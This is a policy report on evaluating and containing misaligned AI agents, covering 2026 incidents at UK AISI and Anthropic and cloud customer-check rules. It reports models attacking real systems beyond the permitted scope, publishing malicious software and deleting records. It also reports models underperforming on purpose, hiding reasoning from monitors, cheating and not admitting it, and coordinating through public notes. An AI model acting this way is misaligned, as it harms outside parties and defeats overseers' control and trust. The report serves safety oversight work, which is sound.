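Suppose testers push a model as hard as they can to carry out an attack, and it succeeds in 1% of attempts. Even if it tried the same attack unasked in every run, it should succeed in no more than about 1% of them. Officials could then tolerate a lot of uncertainty about whether it is inclined to try.

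This protection disappears as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but within months OpenAI had models that solved it every time. For those models the second factor is close to 1, so the risk that they attack a similar network without being asked depends almost entirely on whether they would try, which Zero Energy did not measure.

The limit was also never as firm as it looks. By the same 95% standard, a model that failed 12 times in a row might still succeed in up to about 22% of attempts. Testers usually run agents separately, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together. And some harmful actions, such as deleting records from a database an agent has already entered, take little skill.

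A misaligned model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to. So far this is evidence only of ability. But if a model did it unasked, a capability test would set too low a limit on what the model can do, so testers can't fully trust that limit without knowing something about the model's inclinations.

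UK AISI's work on self-replication shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, look for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help. In December 2025 UK AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, seen only under tightly controlled conditions. None of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. That was reassuring, but it soon stopped being true of the models UK AISI tested.

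### What testers can reuse

Much of what UK AISI built to test for misuse is also useful for studying misalignment. Its simulated networks let agents act over many steps, and its staff know how to read the long transcripts. Its relationships with developers give it access to models before release and permission to switch off filters.

The security skills used to test for misuse also help in assessing misalignment. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers it was using. Testers who can find such flaws can probably also find ways for an agent to escape its environment.

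The access that testers get for misuse tests may not be enough to assess misalignment. Staff can see whether an agent reached its target in a hacking test, but they need its written reasoning to judge why it did something. In UK AISI's first published alignment tests, Anthropic provided this reasoning in full, but OpenAI did not.

Laboratories built for misuse testing also need to change their facilities before they study misalignment. They can treat the model as a dangerous tool and concentrate on keeping outsiders away from it, but misalignment research also requires preventing the model itself from harming people outside the laboratory. UK AISI had not made that change as of July 2026.

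### UK AISI's tests for sabotage

UK AISI has also built tests specifically for misalignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They tried to make each model believe it was a research assistant inside Anthropic. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the users and invented the results of the assistant's actions.

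The assistant's job was to monitor or change the behavior of an AI model, for example by producing training data that would make the model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers varied whether that model was the assistant's own or a different one, and whether a user was present. In each task, the assistant had chances to do the work badly on purpose.

They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. People reviewed a sample of the runs that an automated grader had flagged and found only false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with research they described as inappropriate or concerning. A refusal is inconvenient, but a supervisor can see it and give the work to someone else.

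This is reasonable evidence against crude sabotage by those models. But Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught, and they tested no other route to harm. The models also date from 2025 and are much less capable than those involved in the incidents of summer 2026.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that training models not to act covertly also made them mention more often that someone might be testing them. OpenAI and Apollo also had evidence that this suspicion reduced covert behavior. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

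Souly and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in two ways, first by counting how often a model raised the possibility of a test without prompting. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. When the tasks were ordinary coding jobs, even the best model was right only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. More realistic software would only partly solve this, because an invitation to weaken a safety measure is suspicious in itself. If a developer's staff gave a model such tasks in real use, though, the model might be equally suspicious there, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior.

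Testers can count a model's suspicions that it is being tested only when it writes them down. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A lower count in a newer model could therefore mean that it suspects tests less often, or that it writes down its suspicions less often. Agents can also discover a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

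### The 122 runs of July 2026

UK AISI began its 122 runs on July 25, 2026, as a routine comparison of two simulated networks using seven models. The hacking filters were off, and agents had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The attempt described earlier to get malicious code into a public software project failed because a human reviewer rejected it.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two:

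| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often each model would start such behavior on its own, because the runs affected one another and a single bad run could have led to several others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

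UK AISI's mistakes contributed to the misbehavior, because some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, according to OpenAI, but UK AISI had given no instructions about how to use the internet.

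UK AISI also had warnings. On July 21, it published a study of cheating, which it defined as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it afterwards. Also on July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Four days later, UK AISI started a hacking test with internet access enabled.

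The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It appears to have kept following a routine that no longer suited the conditions, even though its own staff had just published evidence that those conditions had changed.

Ordinary security monitoring detected unusual outbound data on July 28, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. UK AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the agents as they worked. It has since begun adding this and now requires staff to justify internet access. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

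### The incidents at Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's hacking tests, as described earlier, ran on machines that were online by mistake. Anthropic has reported four resulting incidents:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
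- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment and called them misalignment. Its investigators had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence the model saw during its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

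The investigators also replayed parts of the incident after changing the evidence Mythos 5 saw. When they added stronger hints that the internet was real, just before it committed to uploading the malicious software, the share of runs in which it mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. When they told it unambiguously that the target was real, it stopped trying to upload the software by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

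These experiments show that the model was less careful than its stated beliefs implied. They don't establish that it knew it was doing harm, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Its behavior looks more like continuing what it had started than following a settled plan. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

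Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behaved better when they suspected a test, but in these incidents the models' belief that nothing was real gave them an excuse to do harm. To correct a result for evaluation awareness, testers therefore have to find out how it affected the model in that test, rather than assume that it improved the model's behavior.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate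 how often they would do so in the real world.

Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI reports that one of its models attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, an outside security company, because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. Models from Meta and Google also broke out during cyber tests in 2026. When several developers rely on the same outside testers, one faulty environment can expose the public to all of their models.

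### Two tests that rank the same models differently

After its own incident, UK AISI turned what had happened into a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed an attack on simulated software projects that were outside the task. OpenAI had meanwhile run its own simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Together with Zero Energy, the results for the two newer models look contradictory:

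| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Solved no runs | Solved every completed run |
| UK AISI's simulated attacks | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI's internal coding tasks | Used for comparison | About half as many flags for serious misbehavior |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was the better aligned model. Socket, a software security company, complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left out independent evidence against this conclusion.

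Both results could be right. OpenAI measured behavior across a large amount of coding work, while UK AISI built a situation that had already led other models to misbehave. A model could be more careful in most coding work and still be more dangerous in that situation. OpenAI's sample is much closer to normal use, but the company was assessing its own product.

UK AISI's figures also mix inclination with ability, because they count completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, UK AISI would have reported almost the same figures. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since UK AISI says Astra engaged in various unsanctioned activities at a higher rate. The older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but that could partly reflect a lack of skill. A propensity test should report attempts separately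 from completed attacks.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal would have been more informative, because testers could have seen whether the model obeyed. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

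UK AISI says the main limitation of these results is that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. It also says past incidents are a valuable guide for designing tests, but that nobody yet knows how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

### Do tests without safeguards matter?

Many people would discount all of this because the testers had turned off the safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was "entirely unsurprising" that UK AISI's agents attacked real targets when the filters were off and the agents had internet access.

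He has a good case as far as customers are concerned. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI says nobody can buy the models in the form it tested, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests.

A filter blocks an action without changing the model's inclination to attempt it. A developer needs to know if a model is safe only because of its filters, and a test with the filters on might not reveal this. Other protections can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

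A more serious doubt is that these agents were told to hack something, and a model that goes too far when told to attack may behave well when told to write a spreadsheet. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and UK AISI's earlier tests, which found no sabotage, weakly support that view. Testers could learn more by running the same scenario four ways, with and without filters and with and without an instruction to hack. If the model misbehaved only when told to hack, officials could worry less about office work and more about hacking tests.

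### Models that developers use internally

Testing a model once before release makes sense for misuse, because the public can't misuse it until then. But such a test would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and would have come too late for two of the models in Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model and an unfinished version of a later product.

OpenAI has moved some checks earlier. Before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever it uses tools inside the company. These changes are sensible, though OpenAI runs the tests and decides what counts as passing.

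A model can pass these tests and still cause harm if the safeguards around it are weak. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a hypothetical developer reconstructed from public documents. They consider propensity tests too immature to provide reliable inputs for a numerical risk estimate, and instead examined whether people could stop a model in time. They questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how quickly agents act, and whether reviewers could keep up with the amount of code agents changed.

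They also found that the documents named someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Developers may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly. A government tester could check by asking who can shut down an agent at three in the morning, and then holding an unannounced drill.

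## Customer checks at cloud providers

An AI agent that escapes its developer still needs computers to run on. If it rents or hijacks them, the cloud company that owns them may be able to cut it off when the developer can't. US officials have been trying since 2021 to make these companies check their customers, but the officials' concern was foreign hackers and, later, foreign AI developers.

### From banks to cloud companies

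Know-your-customer rules require US banks to verify customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, or "compute".

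Their main argument is that cloud access is easier to control than chips. Once a company has exported a chip, it can't take the chip back or control its use. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can end access at any time.

Under their scheme, a provider would collect the customer's identity, including its directors and owners, the amount of computing it uses, and its purpose. Identity is fairly easy to check against public registries. The amount can be worked out from the bill, which records the type of chip and the hours of use. For example, suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total is

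10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

A customer's purpose is much harder to verify, because training a model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing. Some providers also sell services that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer has connected its chips, which tends to differ between training and running a model.

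The full checks would apply only above a threshold, initially set at roughly the amount of computing used to train leading models such as GPT-4. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. The scheme would miss smaller models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

### The January 2024 proposal

The US proposal is based on two executive orders. President Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were hard to trace when they rented American servers for an attack and then quickly moved to others. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

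Commerce combined the two in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, sets out these steps:

1. Before opening an account, the provider finds out whether the customer and its ultimate owners are all "U.S. persons", such as citizens and American companies. If they are, the rule does not apply to the account.
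2. For anyone else, the provider collects and verifies names, addresses and owners. It also records means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account.
3. If it can't verify a customer, it follows written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
4. It keeps these records for two years after the account closes or was last used, and certifies its program to Commerce every year.
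5. It reports to Commerce within 15 days when it knows that a deal with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report includes the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the dates of the training run.
6. Commerce can order providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign people or countries that use American servers for attacks.

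Providers would also have to make foreign companies that resell their services run similar checks.

The rule's list of dangerous abilities includes a form of misalignment, evading human control through deception. But the rule treats that ability as a reason to watch the foreign customer training the model, and doesn't require anyone to report what the model does.

In February 2024, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) predicted a final rule within months. Instead, Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. His own 2021 order still seems to be in effect. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) marks only Biden's order as revoked, and extends for another year the emergency that both orders addressed.

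Commerce has apparently neither finished nor withdrawn the proposal, which AGORA lists as not yet enacted. In March 2026 it withdrew a separate draft on chip exports, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). Commerce could presumably still finish the identity-check rule under the 2021 order, but no order authorizes the duty to report training any longer.

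### Checks through export licenses

Commerce has meanwhile imposed customer checks through licenses to export chips. In January 2026 it began to decide case by case whether to license sales of the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China, instead of presuming it would refuse. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must describe how the buyer will check its own customers. The exporter must also list any cloud users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and confirm that military users will not get remote access.

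Some of these conditions resemble those in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that Commerce had still not issued a replacement a year later. For the United Arab Emirates, Commerce now approves access to advanced chips one organization at a time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

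A 2023 bill in Congress would have banned companies from giving users in China cloud access to restricted chips, and more recent bills would let Congress veto some chip sales. The law firm Morgan Lewis, reviewing the rules for data centers in February 2026, mentions no act of Congress that requires cloud companies in general to check their customers.

Export licenses can tell officials who uses American chips abroad. They don't cover an American developer running its own agents on servers at home.

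### Four cases

Suppose Commerce had put the 2024 proposal into force unchanged. A provider's part in four kinds of incident would look roughly like this:

| Case | What the provider would see | Whom it would tell | What it could shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign group trains a dangerous model | The group's name, owners, payments and amount of computing | Commerce, within 15 days | The group's account |
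| An agent rents servers with a stolen or invented identity | A customer whose details may not check out | Commerce, in a yearly certification; the police, if it suspects a crime | The account, but not copies of the agent elsewhere |
| An agent runs on a hacked customer's account | A verified customer behaving oddly | The customer, and perhaps the police | The account, which also stops the customer's own work |
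| A developer's model misbehaves in the developer's own data center | Nothing, because no outside provider is involved | Nobody | Nothing |

The proposal fits the case of the foreign group best, but a determined group could still get around it. It could set up an American company with American owners on paper, although the provider would have to make reasonable efforts to check. It could also divide the work among several providers. Under Egan and Heim's warning levels, a group that split a threshold-sized training run equally among five providers would reach 20% of the threshold at each and set off no warning. Bankers call a similar tactic "structuring", in which customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Structuring is harder with AI, because developers prefer to train on one large, closely connected cluster of chips. Even if Commerce identified a dangerous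 customer, it could not force providers to act on an order for 180 days, twice as long as the training run in the earlier example, though a provider could choose to close the account sooner.

An agent using a false identity is more plausible than it was in 2023, when Egan and Heim mentioned in a footnote that an AI model might seek more computing power to copy itself. In UK AISI's July tests, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. A company that checks documents is harder to fool, and an agent posing as an invented foreign customer might well fail the check. A stolen American identity would work better, because an account that passed as American would be exempt from the rest of the rule.

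Egan and Heim's threshold would probably miss such an agent, because running a few copies of a model takes far less computing than training one. Commerce's identity checks would also apply to small accounts, including free trials. If a provider discovered the agent, its records of payments and internet addresses could help it find other accounts the agent had opened. Other providers could check their own customer records for the same details.

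Identity checks do not help when an agent hijacks a real customer's account or software, as happened at Modal in July. The proposal also included a more useful program for detecting warning signs, such as unusual activity or a report that someone had broken into an account. The provider could respond by changing passwords, suspending the account or calling the police. The program was optional, and providers that ran it would be exempt from the identity checks. A provider that chose the identity checks instead would have to describe its detection tools to Commerce but not run the full program.

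The last case is the most common one in the evidence from summer 2026, and it includes the agents' first escapes at OpenAI. The proposal defined a customer as someone who contracts with a cloud provider, so when a developer uses its own computers, there is no customer to check. If an American developer rented the computers instead, it would be exempt. The cloud company could cut off the whole developer, but it would have no reason to, since it expects heavy use from a company that trains AI models.

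Egan and Heim suggest extending the scheme to developers' in-house computing, which they think would probably need new legal authority. Even then, the scheme would mostly give the government information it already has. Officials already knew who OpenAI was, that it used a great deal of computing and that it was building AI models. They didn't know that its agents were leaving one another notes and reaching the internet, which they would have to learn from a developer's own monitoring and incident reports.

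### Containing an escaped agent

Customer checks could still help once an agent has left its developer's systems. Their main benefit would be that providers already keep good records, have staff who can suspend an account and know which officials to call. The proposal's definition of malicious cyber activity doesn't require a human attacker, so a provider could apply it to an attack without first establishing who or what was behind it.

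The deadlines are a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, so a report due within 15 days could have arrived after the attack had ended. To contain an agent, a provider would need a contact who answered at any hour and clear authority to suspend an account before investigating. It would also need to keep access records for American customers, because an agent can hijack their accounts just as easily.

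An agent with copies at several providers could keep running after one provider shuts off its account, so providers would have to tell one another quickly which accounts to look for. American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, but federal officials have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to violate it. Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

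### What banking suggests about reporting

From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Egan and Heim conclude that cloud regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties.

Penalties can also produce too many reports. Suppose a report costs a provider $500 in staff time, and failing to file a required one could bring a fine of $250,000, the basic maximum in the 2024 proposal. If the government noticed one missing report in ten, filing would be cheaper whenever the chance that the report was required exceeded

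$500 ÷ ($250,000 × 1/10) = 2%

A careful provider would therefore report even a case with just over a 2% chance of qualifying. About 49 of every 50 such reports would be unnecessary, and Commerce staff would have to read them all.

The banking history supports part of this reasoning, because reporting rose after the fine. But it doesn't show how many of the extra reports were useful, and Egan and Heim give no figure for how often bank reports lead investigators to a crime. They do report that financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and that the 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to the Treasury unit that receives their reports. The institutions spent roughly $178 for every dollar budgeted for that unit, but without a measure of results, it is impossible to say whether the money was well spent.

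Excess reporting should be a smaller problem for large training runs, because a provider can count operations and few customers run that many. Excess reporting would be worse for suspicious behavior, where a provider has to guess, but strange behavior is also the main way a provider would notice an agent on a hacked account. Calls about attacks in progress should probably go to a separate team so that they don't wait behind routine filings.

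### Cost and privacy

Cloud companies told the Commerce Department that checking customers would be expensive. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, calls the requirements potentially burdensome and notes that they would also cover services such as proxies, which relay internet traffic. Some commenters feared that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, and others thought that skilled hackers would evade the checks.

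Commerce replied that each provider could fit its program to its size and risks, and those with good security could apply for an exemption. It assumed a manager would need about two weeks to develop a program, plus up to a week a year to process reports on resellers and AI training. But it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, so the total cost was uncertain. Egan and Heim's scheme would be cheaper because it covers only the largest users, who can afford the paperwork. But it could miss an escaped agent, which might use far less compute than the threshold.

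The privacy objection is that providers would have to hold addresses, payment details and connection records for many people who had done nothing wrong. Commenters also worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. The proposal would restrict who could see the records, and Egan and Heim stress that a provider can use billing records to measure how much computing a customer uses, without reading the customer's code or data. Their answer is convincing for large training runs but less so for the 2024 proposal, which would collect personal details from every foreign customer, however small.

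A rule meant to contain AI agents could require providers to collect less information about customers. To stop an agent on a hijacked account, a provider needs recent access logs and a way to reach the account's owner, but not a copy of the owner's passport. Identity documents matter more when an agent opens its own accounts, but even then a provider could ask for stronger proof of identity only when a new customer wants many servers or behaves suspiciously.

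## Broad and threat-specific mandates for AI oversight bodies

The cloud rules were narrow because the officials who wrote them were thinking of foreign hackers. People who set up an agency make a similar choice between a broad mandate, which covers the risks of AI in general, and a threat-specific one, which covers named dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A broad mandate lets staff work on a new danger without waiting for new instructions, which should help with misalignment. A threat-specific mandate makes an agency easier to hold to account. If its mandate is biological weapons, for example, anyone can ask what it has done about them. A specific mandate also keeps a small staff from dividing its time among problems as different as job losses and faked videos.

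The US government's main AI testing center has worked under both broad and threat-specific mandates. The wording of its mandate narrowed in 2025, but funding, turnover among its directors and White House control explain more of what happened to it afterwards.

### How one task crowds out another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding one task can lead people to neglect another. Suppose a worker spends *t*₁ units of effort on one task and *t*₂ on a second, and earns *a*₁ and *a*₂ per unit. In the simplest case the two kinds of effort are interchangeable, so only the total, *T*, tires the worker. For a given total, the reward is

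*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂(*T* − *t*₁) = *a*₂*T* + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)*t*₁

If *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂, every unit of effort moved to the first task raises the reward, so all of it goes there. For example, imagine testers with ten weeks to spend, whose superiors give 3 points of credit for a week on misuse and 2 for a week on misalignment:

All ten weeks on misuse: 10 × 3 = 30 points

Five weeks on each: 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 25 points

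The testers would make the same choice if a week on misalignment earned 2.9 points. A mandate that covers both tasks changes nothing in this model unless it also changes the rewards. If ministers and legislators only ask about misuse, an agency will work only on misuse, even if its mandate also covers misalignment.

Real agencies are less extreme. Some testers care about misalignment regardless of what their superiors reward, and a tenth report on hacking probably earns less credit than the first. Testing for hacking and testing for misalignment also overlap, since a simulated network built for a hacking test can show what AI agents do without being asked.

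But the model helps explain why American workplace inspectors neglected health hazards. Superiors can only reward what they can measure, and work on health hazards was hard to measure. Work on propensity tests is too. For such cases, Holmström and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for the measurable task or giving the two tasks to different people.

### Do agencies with several goals perform worse?

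*Too Many Things to Do* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Biber, applied similar reasoning to government. It argued that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with the main one. The US Forest Service, for instance, long put selling timber ahead of protecting wildlife. Splitting an agency doesn't remove such a conflict, because the two new agencies can obstruct each other. Another option is for an outside agency focused on the neglected goal to review the original agency's decisions.

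In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan found that US federal agencies that combined regulation with other work performed worse on average. He also studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected the government's oil revenue and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Many people blamed that combination for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Carrigan put more weight on politics, because elected officials had wanted more drilling for years. An agency responsible only for safety would have faced the same pressure.

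Misuse tests and misalignment tests mostly compete for time and money, which is a milder problem than the conflict at the Minerals Management Service. But the American AI center also has the more serious kind of conflict, because it evaluates companies' models and serves as the industry's main contact in government.

### The American center's change of mandate

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, founded the center in November 2023 after President Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center worked with more than 200 companies, universities and other partners to develop ways of measuring risk and promote good practice.

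The broad remit did not protect every subject within it. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), who works at the research institute Data & Society, recalls asking at the first public workshop for issues such as bias to be part of every working group. That did not happen, and a proposed group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security". Oduro regards this as an early sign of what followed, so the narrowing had already started under Biden.

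On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and gave it a new list of tasks. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate AI capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also directs the center to compare American and foreign systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as largely unchanged.

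This list does not clearly cover misalignment. The center is supposed to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but no equivalent item covers an American model that acts against its own developer. The words "such as" do leave the list open, however. The word "demonstrable" excludes only dangers that nobody can show to be real, so an official could have called misalignment speculative in 2025 but not after July 2026.

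In January 2026, the center's staff had already asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. The request covers attacks through the data an agent reads, models that someone has tampered with, and models that harm security with no attacker involved, including those that "pursue misaligned objectives".

This is conversion, because the staff brought misalignment under a security mandate without changing the mandate. The October practices for control incidents, which the center helped to issue, rest on the same idea. This approach works well for an agent that breaks into a computer, but less well for a model that quietly does bad safety research for its developer, since that may not breach anyone's security until much later.

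### More testing and less publication

By May 2026 the center had testing agreements with five leading developers. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards weakened or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

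This access would be very useful for studying misalignment, though the announcement describes only tests of abilities and risks related to national security. The announcement soon disappeared from the center's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials ordered its removal.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The center continued testing for the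 government.

The halt was partial. In July the center published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), which covers a Chinese model, and six days later it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the joint assessment gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. According to Shen, the assessment did not name the American models, so readers could not tell which was the most dangerous.

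The center stopped publishing even some findings about Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why it no longer published information on the models' propaganda and censorship. The center's mandate names "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI as one of the dangers it covers, so naming a threat did not guarantee that the public would hear about it.

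The agents that broke into outside systems that summer ran on American models. The center has not made public any findings about why those models misbehaved. UK AISI, by contrast, published its study of cheating and a detailed report on its own incident.

### Directors and White House control

The center had two directors in quick succession. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to an official, Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. NIST's director then became acting head while keeping his existing job.

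In November the center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

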